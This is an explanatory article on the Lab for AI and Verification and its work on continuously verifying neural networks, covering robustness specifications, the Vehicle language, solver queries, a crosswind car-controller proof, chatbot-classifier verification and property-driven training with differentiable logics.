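# The Lab for AI and Verification and the continuous verification of neural networks

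## What is continuous verification, and how did the lab come to it?

The Lab for AI and Verification (LAIV) is a research group that the computer scientist Ekaterina Komendantskaya founded at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh in 2019. Its members work on proving that neural networks, and larger systems that contain them, meet written requirements. Their central idea is continuous verification, in which engineers train a network, check it against a requirement and, if it fails, change it and check again until a version passes. Software verification has traditionally treated the program as fixed and tried to prove it correct, but neural networks might need a different approach.

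### Networks, specifications and solvers

A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers, N : ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ, built from small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. Nobody writes the weights by hand. A training algorithm adjusts them little by little to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers on a set of examples. The slides of a talk by Komendantskaya, Kienitz and Kokke (2020), *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning*, use about the smallest case there is, a single neuron that computes the logical "and" of two inputs. Training on the four rows of the truth table might produce

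S(−0.9 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂)

where S returns 1 if its argument is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Two ones give a sum of 0.1 and hence the output 1; a one and a zero give −0.4 and hence 0. This is one of infinitely many solutions, a fact on which the whole idea of continuous verification turns out to depend.

A specification is a precise logical statement of what a network must do. Most have the form "for every input that satisfies condition P, the output satisfies condition Q". A solver is a tool that automatically decides whether such a statement is true by searching for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output does not satisfy Q. As Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, the solver either finds a counterexample or determines that none exists. The second result covers infinitely many inputs at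 once, which testing cannot do. Some solvers are general, such as Z3, an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver that handles logical formulas about many kinds of arithmetic. Marabou, the solver that appears most often in the lab's work, handles only neural networks.

In a theorem prover such as Agda, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle/HOL or Imandra, a person builds a proof and the computer checks each step. These proofs can establish claims that network solvers cannot express, for example about where a car will be at every future moment, but they take skilled labour to build.

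The specification that drew most researchers into the field is robustness. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for the eye to notice could make an accurate image classifier give the wrong answer. Komendantskaya, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Verification for the Masses (of AI graduates)*, illustrate the effect with a handwritten 0 that a network classifies correctly until someone adds a faint pattern, after which the network labels it a 3 with 92% confidence. To rule this out around a sample input x̂, one first defines the ε-ball, the set of all inputs no further than ε from the sample:

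B(x̂, ε) = {x ∈ ℝⁿ : ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε}

The network is robust at x̂ if it assigns every x in this ball to the class of x̂. A common variant uses the raw output instead of the class and requires ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ for every x in the ball, where δ is a small constant.

A network cannot learn this property from training data alone, because a data set is a finite list of points, while the formula begins "for all x" and also covers inputs outside the data set. A low loss at the centre of the ball does not limit what the function does very close to it. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, trained accurate image classifiers in the ordinary way, on pictures of clothing and of traffic signs, and then checked them with Marabou. Depending on the data set and the definition of robustness, the property held for between 0 and 1.5% of the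 test images.

### The argument of 2020

The term "continuous verification" comes from the short paper that accompanied the talk, Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz's *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning* (2020). They think the usual verification methods can't simply be applied to an easily fooled network as they would be to a buggy program, first of all because a network has no meaningful parts. A programmer can isolate the routine that computes braking distance and prove it correct, but no neuron or layer in a driving network corresponds to braking distance. Only the inputs and outputs have meaning, so the verifier has to treat the network as one function, restrict its inputs and state what must hold of its outputs.

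The size of the network then matters a great deal, because the entire network becomes part of the query that the solver must answer. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. A modest classifier might have one hidden layer of 128 neurons and an output layer of 10, one per digit. The hidden layer needs 784 × 128 = 100,352 weights and 128 biases, and the output layer needs another 128 × 10 = 1,280 weights and 10 biases. The query therefore contains 101,770 constants and 784 unknowns, and each unknown occurs at least 1,280 times. Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz judged that this would overwhelm any SMT solver, although the network is tiny by the standards of machine learning.

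Their judgement has held up better for general solvers than for specialised ones. A year later, Casadio and colleagues ran Marabou on clothing classifiers with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, or 79,510 constants by the same count. These networks are still far smaller than the vision system of a car.

The arithmetic is also a problem, because many activation functions (sigmoid, tanh, softmax) involve exponentials. Z3 solves linear problems well and can handle some multiplication, but it has no general method for exponentials. The solver MetiTarski accepts them, but according to its documentation there is little hope of a proof with more than four or five continuous variables, and the digit classifier has 784.

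All of these problems arise when engineers apply discrete tools to an object produced by a continuous process, and that process also offers a way to avoid them. Conventional verification assumes a unique object, usually written by hand, that an engineer must accept or reject as it is. But infinitely many settings of the weights compute "and", and a great many digit classifiers are about equally accurate, so there is no reason to prefer a particular one. If the solver cannot handle one network, an engineer can verify and deploy another.

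Komendantskaya and colleagues list several ways of getting that other network:

- **Shrinking it**, by pruning connections or by storing the weights at lower precision. The talk separates retraining a smaller network from reducing the existing one to a provably equivalent form, which preserves its behaviour.
- **Linearising it**, by replacing curved activation functions with straight segments during or after training, so that a solver for linear arithmetic is enough.
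- **Retraining it with constraints**, either by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the outputs break the specification, or by alternating verification with adversarial training, in which the network learns from the worst nearby inputs that an attack can find.

Shrinking and linearising make the question easier for a solver to decide. Retraining is what makes a favourable answer more likely.

The result is a loop in which engineers train a network, check it with a verifier and, if it fails, reduce, reshape or retrain it and check it again. The loop may run indefinitely, since new data can prompt retraining at any time, and in the authors' phrase "verification becomes part of the object construction". The diagram in the slides by Komendantskaya and colleagues also includes changing the constraints. This is realistic, because first specifications are often wrong, but it is also the step that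 is easiest to abuse. An engineer who lowers ε until the network passes has proved a weaker property than the one originally required.

The paper also requires any network swapped in to have "reasonable prediction accuracy". A network that returns the same output for every input satisfies the δ version of robustness but is useless, so the specification has to be used together with the data. A proof applies only to the network that passed, so any later retraining, however slight, requires another check.

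### Robustness as a type

The lab's first implementation grew out of student projects. In 2019 Komendantskaya and colleagues compared three ways of verifying the "and" neuron. When students combined Python with Z3, the solver had no access to the network. It could only generate a finite grid of test inputs for Python to run, and someone had to prove by hand that the grid was fine enough. Coq allowed direct definitions and general theorems but computed badly. When students ran the neuron on two inputs of 1, Coq printed a few hundred lines of partly evaluated functions. The third option, F*, is a programming language from Microsoft that passes proof obligations to Z3. It proved automatically that the neuron returns 1 for all real inputs within 0.3 of 1.

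F* does this through refinement types. A type says what kind of value an expression has, and a refinement adds a condition, so that x : ℝ {x > 0} describes the positive real numbers. An SMT solver checks the conditions. Robustness fits this notation exactly:

f : (x : ℝⁿ {‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε}) → (y : ℝ {y = ŷ})

In words, f takes any input within ε of the sample x̂ and returns ŷ, the sample's class. Checking that a network has this type is the same as proving it robust at x̂.

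The "and" neuron shows how the type and the training loop fit together. Suppose the type requires an output of 1 whenever both inputs are within 0.1 of 1. The worst case is when both inputs are 0.9, where the sum is −0.9 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 0. Since S(0) = 1, the neuron just passes. If the tolerance is 0.11, the worst sum is −0.01 and the neuron fails. A conventional verifier would report the failure and stop. But a neuron with a bias of −0.8 also computes "and" correctly on all four rows of the truth table, and it passes for any tolerance up to 0.2.

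Kokke, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2020), in *Neural networks, secure by construction*, turned the idea into two libraries, StarChild for F* and Lazuli for Liquid Haskell, another language with refinement types. Users state the desired type and leave the rest to the type checker, without needing to know about SMT solvers. They train the network in Python, and a tool then translates it into F*. As one would expect from the parameter count, Kokke and colleagues found that SMT solvers do not scale to the sizes that neural network verification requires.

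The retraining half of the loop was also missing. Komendantskaya and colleagues saw retraining as a form of program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program of a given type. If a network f does not have the type, synthesis should generate an f′ that does. But the languages they used had no synthesis algorithm that resembled training, and the Python code trained the networks without using the type they would later have to satisfy.

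### A change of meaning

In 2020 "continuous" had mainly its mathematical sense. The term was proposed for methods that exploit the continuous nature of machine learning, where a continuum of candidate networks is available. The loop also implied the sense of "repeated", which soon became the main one. By 2021 Casadio and colleagues were describing a "continuous verification cycle" of retraining with a given property in mind. They wanted that property at the centre of development because several popular methods of training for robustness aim at different properties from one another. The natural definition of robustness, for example, requires the correct class to keep the highest score, but picking out the highest score is not differentiable, so gradient-based training has to substitute some other condition. Engineers can thus train for one property and verify another without noticing.

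In 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues made the complaint more general. They argued that training and verification had developed as parallel pipelines, each with its own version of the property and even of the network, with no guarantee that the versions agreed. They called for a single language from which a compiler would produce both the training objective and the solver's queries. Vehicle, a language that members of the lab had been developing, is an attempt at this. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) report in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that engineers can now use one Vehicle specification to train a network, verify it and export the result to a theorem prover. The export matters for the loop because the proof about the rest of the system assumes only that the network meets its specification, so engineers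 can replace the network without redoing that proof.

Not every application completes the whole cycle. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) describes Vehicle as the "single source of truth" for a verified controller of antibiotic doses, and uses one specification for both Marabou and Rocq. However, the team trained the network on synthetic dosing data. They recommend training on the specification but treat it as beyond the paper's scope.

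Continuous verification is compatible with continuous integration and monitoring after deployment, but is distinct from both. Continuous integration, in software engineering, means rebuilding and testing a program whenever a programmer changes it. Those tests check changes made for other reasons, whereas in continuous verification a failed check is the reason for the change, and the check is a proof over a whole region of inputs. Monitoring after deployment means watching a network in use and raising an alarm when something looks wrong. It covers only the inputs that arrive, but it can catch conditions that nobody thought to specify.

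### People and funding

The lab opened in March 2019 because Heriot-Watt had over a dozen master's degrees in AI and robotics and a growing number of students who wanted to write dissertations on verification, but no verification courses in those degrees. Heriot-Watt University's *Lab For AI Verification (LAIV)* page describes the original plan as a local hub where roboticists from the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics and the National Robotarium could meet logicians and programming language researchers. Komendantskaya still leads the lab and now holds chairs at Southampton and Heriot-Watt, according to the University of Southampton's *Professor Ekaterina Komendantskaya* page.

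The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the Research Institute in Verified Trustworthy Software Systems provided early funding. The institute funded CONVENER, short for "Continuous Verification of Neural Networks", which Komendantskaya led with David Aspinall of Edinburgh. CONVENER supported the refinement type libraries and the comparison of robustness definitions.

A larger project, AISEC ("AI Secure and Explainable by Construction"), joined Heriot-Watt with Edinburgh and Strathclyde. According to Heriot-Watt University's *The AISEC project*, it aimed to translate legal and safety policies into properties that a type checker can enforce, with autonomous vehicles and chatbots as test cases. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funded it, but published funding figures differ. The University of Southampton calls it a £3M project, while Imperial College London's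 page about CONVENER gives £800K for one numbered grant. The University of Edinburgh's *AISEC* record lists two awards totalling about £838,000, for work from September 2020 to December 2024. The £800K is most plausibly one share of the total, since three universities took part.

Several collaborators appear repeatedly in later chapters. Robert Atkey of Strathclyde worked on the refinement types. Matthew Daggitt, who came to the lab as a research associate and is now at the University of Western Australia, is the first author of the 2026 Vehicle paper. Guy Katz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem is one of the developers of Marabou, and Grant Passmore of the company Imandra brought in an industrial theorem prover.

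Komendantskaya and Atkey also have a project under Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. ARIA lists the project, "Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML", in the programme's theory strand, where researchers design languages for specifications, neural controllers and proofs that a computer can check. Since it began, the programme has dropped its plan to fund specialised AI systems and gained a new director, Nora Ammann. In May 2026 it published a revised thesis that concentrates on verification tools and cybersecurity. When ARIA announced the change of director, it said that the contracts, funding and objectives of the tooling area, which includes the theory strand, would not change.

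## How does Vehicle turn one specification into training, checking and proof?

Vehicle's main purpose is to connect what a solver can prove about a network with what a theorem prover can prove about a car, starting from a specification that an engineer writes once. The solver works with normalised, unitless numbers, while the theorem prover works with physical quantities such as distances in metres and wind speeds.

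### The embedding gap

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) begins with an ordinary program s that needs a function nobody knows how to write, such as one that gives the right steering correction for a given position. Engineers train a network f to approximate this function. Networks learn best from small numbers of similar size, so an embedding function e converts the real quantities into normalised ones, and an unembedding function u converts the network's output back. The finished program is s(u ∘ f ∘ e), where e runs first, then f, then u.

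The aim is to prove a system property Ψ, and the proof splits into three lemmas:

- **Ξ(f).** The trained network f has the network property Ξ, which concerns normalised numbers.
- **For every g, Ξ(g) implies Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e).** Any network with that property, together with its conversions, satisfies a requirement Φ in meaningful units. Daggitt and colleagues call Φ the solution property.
- **For every h, Φ(h) implies Ψ(s(h)).** Any component that satisfies Φ makes the whole system satisfy Ψ.

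Solvers are good at proving Ξ(f). They have handled networks with up to millions of neurons, while the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside a theorem prover had a few hundred. Theorem provers are good at proving the lemma about the system, which does not mention the network. Neither tool suits the lemma between these two.

Solvers fail there because the conversions may involve arbitrary computation and the problem space may contain discrete values. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input that can only be "yes" or "no", encoded as 0 and 1. The exact constraint is "x = 0 or x = 1", but each such "or" greatly increases the computation needed for verification, so users usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead. The solver then has to cover meaningless values such as 0.97. A theorem prover can express the conversions easily, but the user would have to write Ξ by hand and reason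 about it. Ξ grows with the number of network inputs, which can reach tens of thousands. Daggitt and colleagues call this lack of a practical method the embedding gap.

One way around the gap is to join the proofs by hand. Samuel Teuber and colleagues combined a network solver with the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove safety for all time, but Daggitt and colleagues noted in 2026 that no computer had checked that the two parts of the proof fitted together.

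The theorem is also a third version of the requirement, alongside the loss function and the solver query, which can already disagree. Without a common language, engineers have only their own judgement to show that all three match. If the versions differ, the system can be unsafe even when every tool works correctly.

### A car in a crosswind

The lab's standard example adapts a 1990 verification problem by Boyer, Green and Moore. A car drives along a straight road 6 units wide in a crosswind. At each step the wind speed changes by at most 1, and a sensor reports the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. A controller c takes the current and previous readings, x and y, and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. The system property is that the car never leaves the road, meaning its position p always stays within 3 units of the centre line.

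The requirement on the controller follows from the equations of motion. Take three successive steps, numbered 0, 1 and 2. At each step the car moves by its own velocity v plus the wind speed w, so

p₁ = p₀ + v₀ + w₁ 
p₂ = p₁ + v₁ + w₂

Between these moves the controller changes the velocity to v₁ = v₀ + c(x, y), and the wind changes to w₂ = w₁ + δ, where δ is at most 1 in size. The second move therefore equals the first move plus c plus δ:

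p₂ = p₁ + (p₁ − p₀) + c(x, y) + δ

The controller cannot see the true positions, only readings with errors η₁ and η₀, so that p₁ = x − η₁ and p₀ = y − η₀. Substituting gives

p₂ = (c(x, y) + 2x − y) − 2η₁ + η₀ + δ

The sensor errors contribute at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 and the wind at most 1. Since the car must stay within 3, the bracket may contribute no more than 3 − 0.75 − 1 = 1.25. This gives the solution property: whenever |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25,

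|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

The term 2x − y, or x + (x − y), is where the car would go if it repeated its last move. The controller must bring that point to within 1.25 of the centre. The controller doesn't need to measure the wind, because the last move already includes the wind's effect.

The range is 3.25 because a car on the road, within 3 of the centre, produces a sensor reading within 3.25. So if the car is on the road at two successive steps, both readings are in range, the requirement applies, and the car is also on the road at the next step. A car that starts at rest on the centre line in still air moves by at most 1 in its first step, which establishes the base case of the induction. The car therefore stays on the road at every later step, however strong the wind eventually becomes. Daggitt and colleagues carried out this induction in Agda.

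Tools that analyse a network and its physical surroundings together usually guarantee safety only for a limited time, and Daggitt and colleagues point out that such tools would not prove this theorem. The problem hardly needs a network, though, because the formula c(x, y) = y − 2x makes the expression exactly zero. Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy, but it is useful because every step of the method fits on a page.

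### Writing the specification

With names and layout slightly changed, the Vehicle specification for the car is:

```
@network
controller : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

scale : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [2]
scale r = foreach i . (r ! i + 4) / 8

inRange : Tensor Real [2] -> Bool
inRange r = forall i . -3.25 <= r ! i <= 3.25

steersBack : Tensor Real [2] -> Bool
steersBack r =
  let c = controller (scale r) ! 0 in
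  -1.25 < c + 2 * (r ! 0) - r ! 1 < 1.25

@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall r . inRange r => steersBack r
```

A tensor is an array of numbers, and `r ! 0` is the first element of `r`, here the current reading. The `@network` line declares a network and its type but does not specify which one. The user supplies the network file when running the compiler, so the same specification works for every network the training loop produces. `@property` marks the statement the network must satisfy.

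Two other declarations bring in outside values. `@parameter` introduces a number that the user will choose later, such as the radius ε in a robustness specification, and `@dataset` introduces a collection too large to write out, such as the images around which the network should be robust.

The numbers in square brackets are part of the types, so a specification that used a third sensor reading would fail the type check before any solver started. The conversion e is written explicitly as `scale`, while u does nothing in this example. The rest of the specification is in metres, so an engineer who knows about cars but not about networks can check it.

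### From the specification to solver queries

Vehicle compiles this specification into a loss function for training, queries for Marabou and code for a theorem prover. For Marabou, the compiler first expands the definitions, which leaves a single formula about the readings and the network. It must then remove the readings, x and y, because Marabou's queries can refer only to the network's inputs, x₀ and x₁, and its output, c. Since x₀ = (x + 4)/8, the compiler can replace x with 8x₀ − 4, and likewise y with 8x₁ − 4. It uses Gaussian elimination to remove variables from equations and Fourier–Motzkin elimination to remove them from inequalities.

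The limits −3.25 and 3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and c + 2x − y becomes c + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4. Marabou searches for counterexamples, so the compiler negates the requirement. The network can break it by steering too far to either side, which gives two queries. Both require x₀ and x₁ to lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625. One adds

c + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25

and the other adds

c + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75

If neither query has a solution, the network satisfies the specification. Larger specifications produce a tree of "and" and "or" nodes with a query at each leaf, and Vehicle combines Marabou's answers according to the tree.

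Writing these queries by hand is risky. If the training team changed the normalisation to (x + 3.5)/7 and nobody updated the query, the limits 0.09375 and 0.90625 would correspond to readings between about −2.84 and 2.84 metres. Marabou would then never examine the edges of the road, and nothing in the query would look wrong.

When a query has a solution, Vehicle converts it back into the original units. Suppose Marabou returned x₀ = 0.75 and x₁ = 0.5 with an output of −2. The left-hand side would be 6, which violates the requirement. Vehicle would report a current reading of 2 metres and a previous reading of 0. An engineer could immediately see that the car drifted 2 metres in one step and that the network cancelled the drift without bringing the car back.

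Vehicle makes Marabou easier to use but does not extend what Marabou can decide. Constraints must be linear, so a specification may not multiply two unknown quantities. It also may not alternate quantifiers, as in "for every position there is a wind speed such that ...". The compiler rejects specifications that break either rule. Some specifications run to more than 300 lines, so the user needs to know where the problem is. To find it, Vehicle reuses its type-checker, replacing the types with unknowns and checking the specification again under rules that track linearity and quantifiers. The checker builds a proof of why the specification is not allowed, and the compiler turns that proof into an error message.

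### What the Agda proofs cover

If the compiler mistranslated the specification, it would bring back the disagreement it was meant to prevent. Daggitt and colleagues therefore defined the exact meaning of the core Vehicle language, the loss functions and the solver queries. They proved in Agda that both translations are sound and that the loss function and the queries are logically equivalent "in some general sense". Training therefore targets the same property that Marabou later checks.

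This does not mean that training will succeed. The proofs also do not cover the export to theorem provers. They apply to a mathematical account of the translations, not to the working compiler, which is a separate program written in Haskell. Vehicle's semantics assumes exact real numbers, whereas networks in practice compute with rounded ones.

### VNN-LIB and CAISAR

VNN-LIB, the standard input language of the annual solver competition VNN-COMP, also aims to improve how people write these specifications, but takes a more basic approach than Vehicle. A query lists constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, and a separate file in the ONNX format contains the network. Cordeiro and colleagues criticised version 1.0 because it had no formal syntax or semantics and could describe only one network at a time. Users had to negate their requirements by hand, and a robustness condition that takes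 one line of mathematics could fill a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes Daggitt, answers much of this criticism. It adds queries about several networks, access to hidden layers, and number types. The team also gave the language a formal semantics and checked the standard's consistency in Agda. ONNX has no formal semantics, so their definition lists what any network format must supply and leaves the details to ONNX. A user who wants the solver to treat a network as a function on real numbers must now declare the type `real`, and so accept the risk that rounding makes the result unsound. Several solver teams had committed to the new version by May 2026, and VNN-COMP planned to use it that year. VNN-LIB remains a language for communicating with solvers, and a tool like Vehicle could generate it.

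CAISAR, from the French research institute CEA-List, is a closer rival. It extends WhyML, the language of the established program verification platform Why3. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) report in *The CAISAR Platform* that CAISAR translates specifications for nine verification tools, including winners of VNN-COMP, whereas Vehicle uses only Marabou. CAISAR also handles support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) and specifications about several networks.

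Daggitt and colleagues' claim that CAISAR does not solve the embedding gap now seems too strong, at least for normalisation. CAISAR lets the user write the conversion in the specification and adds it to the network as extra operations, so the solver checks an enlarged network that accepts the original units. Vehicle instead rewrites the constraints and leaves the network unchanged.

Alberti and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The engineers' requirements use real distances and speeds, while the usual benchmark files contain normalised values. The solver PyRAT settled six of ten properties within its time limit using the benchmark files, but only two when the network included the conversion between these values. Another solver, nnenum, settled all ten with the benchmark files. With the conversion included, it settled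 seven, with the same answers and in similar times, and crashed on the other three. The Python version of Marabou reported counterexamples to four true properties, in one case even with the benchmark file. An engineer using that tool alone could have been misled, so CAISAR's ability to compare solvers is an advantage.

Neither CAISAR nor Vehicle directly supports alternating quantifiers. Vehicle is more useful when a project needs more than a solver's result, because it also produces the training loss and passes that result to a proof about the larger system.

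### When nobody can write the specification

This all assumes that someone can state what the network should do. One line of algebra is enough for a car on a straight road, but no formula defines which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Komendantskaya and Guy Katz named this "the problem of the missing spec" in a project described by Imperial College London. Daggitt and colleagues accept that, for this reason, Vehicle is not easy to apply to vision or language.

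The lab's most detailed response, *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024), considers a chatbot that must admit to being a machine whenever a user asks. People can ask this in endless ways, so the team built the specification from examples. They used 6,800 sentences from a data set called R-U-A-Robot, half of which ask about the speaker's identity, and 2,917 medical and non-medical queries. An existing language model, Sentence-BERT, turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier assigned it a class. The specification requires the classifier to correctly classify every point in certain regions around known sentences.

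The difficulty is choosing the regions. Most points near a sentence do not correspond to any sentence, so a proof about a region may cover no real text. Casadio and colleagues therefore measured both the share of regions that a solver could verify and the share of newly reworded sentences that fell inside the regions. They compared fixed-size cubes with boxes fitted around a sentence and several variants of it, such as versions with misspellings, changed word order or new phrasing. They then retrained the classifier adversarially within each region.

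| Data set | Regions | Reworded sentences inside | Verified before retraining | Verified after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 1.95% | 88.67% | 98.22% |
| R-U-A-Robot | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 38.47% | 1.79% | 18.46% |
| R-U-A-Robot | Boxes around word changes | 47.67% | 11.69% | 45.12% |
| Medical | Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 0.09% | 97.86% | 99.60% |
| Medical | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 28.49% | 37.96% | 62.57% |
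| Medical | Boxes around rephrasings | 28.74% | 61.57% | 82.24% |

The solver ERAN produced the figures for the smallest cubes, and Marabou produced the rest. The smallest cubes pass almost every check but are nearly useless because they contain so few reworded sentences, only 10 of 11,209 on the medical data. The fitted boxes do better than the larger cubes on both measures. On the medical data their average volume is about 200 times greater, yet the solver verified more of them, so shape matters as well as size. Simply adding rephrased sentences to the training data reduced the share of boxes verified, to 38.22% on the medical data. The results also depend on the solver. On the retrained medical classifier, α,β-CROWN verified 88.41% of the boxes, while Marabou verified 82.24%.

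The share of reworded sentences includes those in all the boxes, even boxes that failed verification, so proofs cover a smaller share. The test sentences also came from the same kinds of rewording that shaped the boxes, which favours the boxes over the cubes.

More basically, the specification itself can be wrong. Casadio and colleagues used the language model Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", and it produced a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation. A box that includes this rewording requires the classifier to treat it as a question about identity, and a solver may prove that it does. When two people checked 50 of Vicuna's rewordings from the R-U-A-Robot data, one judged that 20% no longer belonged to the original class and the other 24%.

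The team suggests discarding rewordings whose numerical representations are too far from the original's, and reporting how often sentences of the wrong class fall inside verified boxes. Such errors may be tolerable in a safety filter, since a chatbot that sometimes says it is a machine without being asked does little harm. But the proof covers only the small classifier, so testing is still needed to check whether Sentence-BERT places a new question inside a verified box.

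## Does training on a specification produce networks that can be verified?

A solver can verify a property only if the network has it, and networks trained on data alone rarely do. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that researchers in both machine learning and verification assume that, in theory, one can optimise a network for any property one wants to verify. Property-driven training attempts this by adding the specification to the loss. It often raises the share of cases that a solver can verify, in one experiment from zero to nearly half. However, the verified networks are very small, and the results depend heavily on how one translates the specification's logic into a number.

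### Training on the worst input

For a network f, a training example x̂ with correct answer ŷ, and a specification φ, property-driven training minimises the average over all examples of

L(ŷ, f(x̂)) + λ · max ⟦φ⟧(ŷ, f(x)), where x ranges over B(x̂, ε)

Here L is the ordinary prediction loss. The logical loss ⟦φ⟧ measures how badly the output at x breaks the specification, and λ sets its weight. The maximum represents "for every x", because if the worst input in the ball satisfies φ, every other input does too.

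Finding the exact maximum would amount to verifying the network, so engineers search for a bad input with projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient of the logical loss shows, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would increase the violation. PGD moves every pixel a small step in that direction. If the image leaves the ball, PGD moves it back to the nearest point inside. After perhaps 20 steps, often from several starting points, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at the worst input found. Researchers use the same search, called an attack, to test finished networks.

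A low loss therefore doesn't prove that a network meets its specification. PGD moves towards a nearby maximum of the loss and can miss a higher one elsewhere in the ball, and a low average can hide a few examples with a high loss. Random testing is even weaker evidence. In their study of clothing and traffic-sign classifiers, Casadio and colleagues found that at least 98% of random points satisfied two of the robustness properties they tested, and they set the measure aside as misleading.

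### Training for one property and checking another

That study, which appeared at a conference in 2022, also asked what each popular training method actually trains for. Casadio and colleagues distinguished four properties, each of which must hold throughout the ε-ball:

- **Classification robustness:** the correct class keeps the highest score. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images to the training set, aims at this.
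- **Standard robustness:** the output moves by at most δ. This is the property they match with adversarial training.
- **Lipschitz robustness:** the output moves by at most L times the distance that the input moved. Some methods train for it by restricting the weights.
- **Strong classification robustness:** the score of the correct class stays above a threshold η. Fischer and colleagues used it in 2019 with their differentiable logic DL2, because it gives a usable gradient and "has the highest score" does not.

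The team trained one network on data alone and three others with a logical loss. They ran Marabou on 200 test images per data set with ε = 0.1. The table gives the percentage of images for which each property held.

| Property checked | Images | Data only | Trained for strong classification | Trained for standard | Trained for Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Clothing | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
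| Classification | Traffic signs | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Standard | Clothing | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| Standard | Traffic signs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |
| Lipschitz | Both | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Training for Lipschitz robustness was the best way to obtain standard robustness, although no network was Lipschitz robust around any image. Casadio and colleagues conclude that engineers should train for a stronger property than the one they want to verify. Their choice of constants may explain part of the effect. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the Lipschitz networks were trained to limit the change in output to 1, which is ten times tighter than the limit of δ = 10 that Marabou checked for standard robustness.

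Training for strong classification robustness, which requires the correct class to score above 0.52, hardly helped. If the outputs are probabilities, a score above 0.52 must be the highest, so the strong property implies the ordinary one. But Marabou could not handle the softmax function that produces probabilities, and these networks returned raw scores, so the correct class could score 0.6 while another scored 5. The team also had to reduce the hidden layer from 100 neurons to 30 before running Marabou. This cut the clothing classifier from 79,510 constants to 23,860.

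A network can also satisfy classification robustness but fail standard robustness, or the reverse. Suppose a network gives a blurred digit a 51% chance of being a 7. If a small change to the image lowers this to 49%, the predicted class may change even though the output has barely moved. A change that raises it to 91% moves the output much further but leaves the class the same. Casadio and colleagues prefer standard robustness for this reason, but most verification research uses classification robustness.

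### How to translate "and"

Most specifications join several requirements with "and". For a digit classifier to be robust, for example, the correct digit must score at least as high as each of the nine others. A differentiable logic combines the violations of these requirements into one loss. If one wrong digit outscores the correct one by 2 and another by 1, the loss combines violations of 2 and 1.

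| Rule for "and" | Combined loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 2 | (1, 0) |
| DL2 (sum) | 3 | (1, 1) |
| QLL, p = 1 | 2.31 | (0.73, 0.27) |
| QLL, p = 5 | 2.001 | (0.993, 0.007) |

The gradient measures how strongly the loss responds to each violation. Taking the maximum matches the logic, since a conjunction is only as well satisfied as its least satisfied part, but training gets no signal about the smaller violation until the larger one has shrunk.

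Fuzzy logics, which build on the work of the logicians Łukasiewicz and Gödel, use degrees of truth from 0 to 1. Gödel logic takes the minimum of two truth values, which has the same drawback as the maximum of two violations. Product logic multiplies them. Łukasiewicz logic adds them and subtracts 1, replacing any negative result with 0, so truth values of 0.4 and 0.5 give 0 and no gradient.

DL2 adds the violations, so both requirements affect training, but it assigns every satisfied requirement a loss of 0. A satisfied requirement therefore contributes no gradient to guide PGD towards a nearby violation. By DL2's main theorem, the loss is 0 exactly when the specification holds. In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) object that this theorem is of little use because the loss never reaches exactly 0 in practice.

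Their alternative, Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), combines violations a and b as

(1/p) · log(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ)

In the example with p = 1, this is log(e² + e) ≈ 2.31. The result approaches the maximum as p grows. Negative values mean that a requirement holds with a margin. The gradient never becomes exactly zero. For specifications without "for every", Capucci and colleagues proved that e^(−loss) equals the degree to which the specification holds in their logic. This gives every value of the loss a logical meaning, but does not limit what happens elsewhere in the ball.

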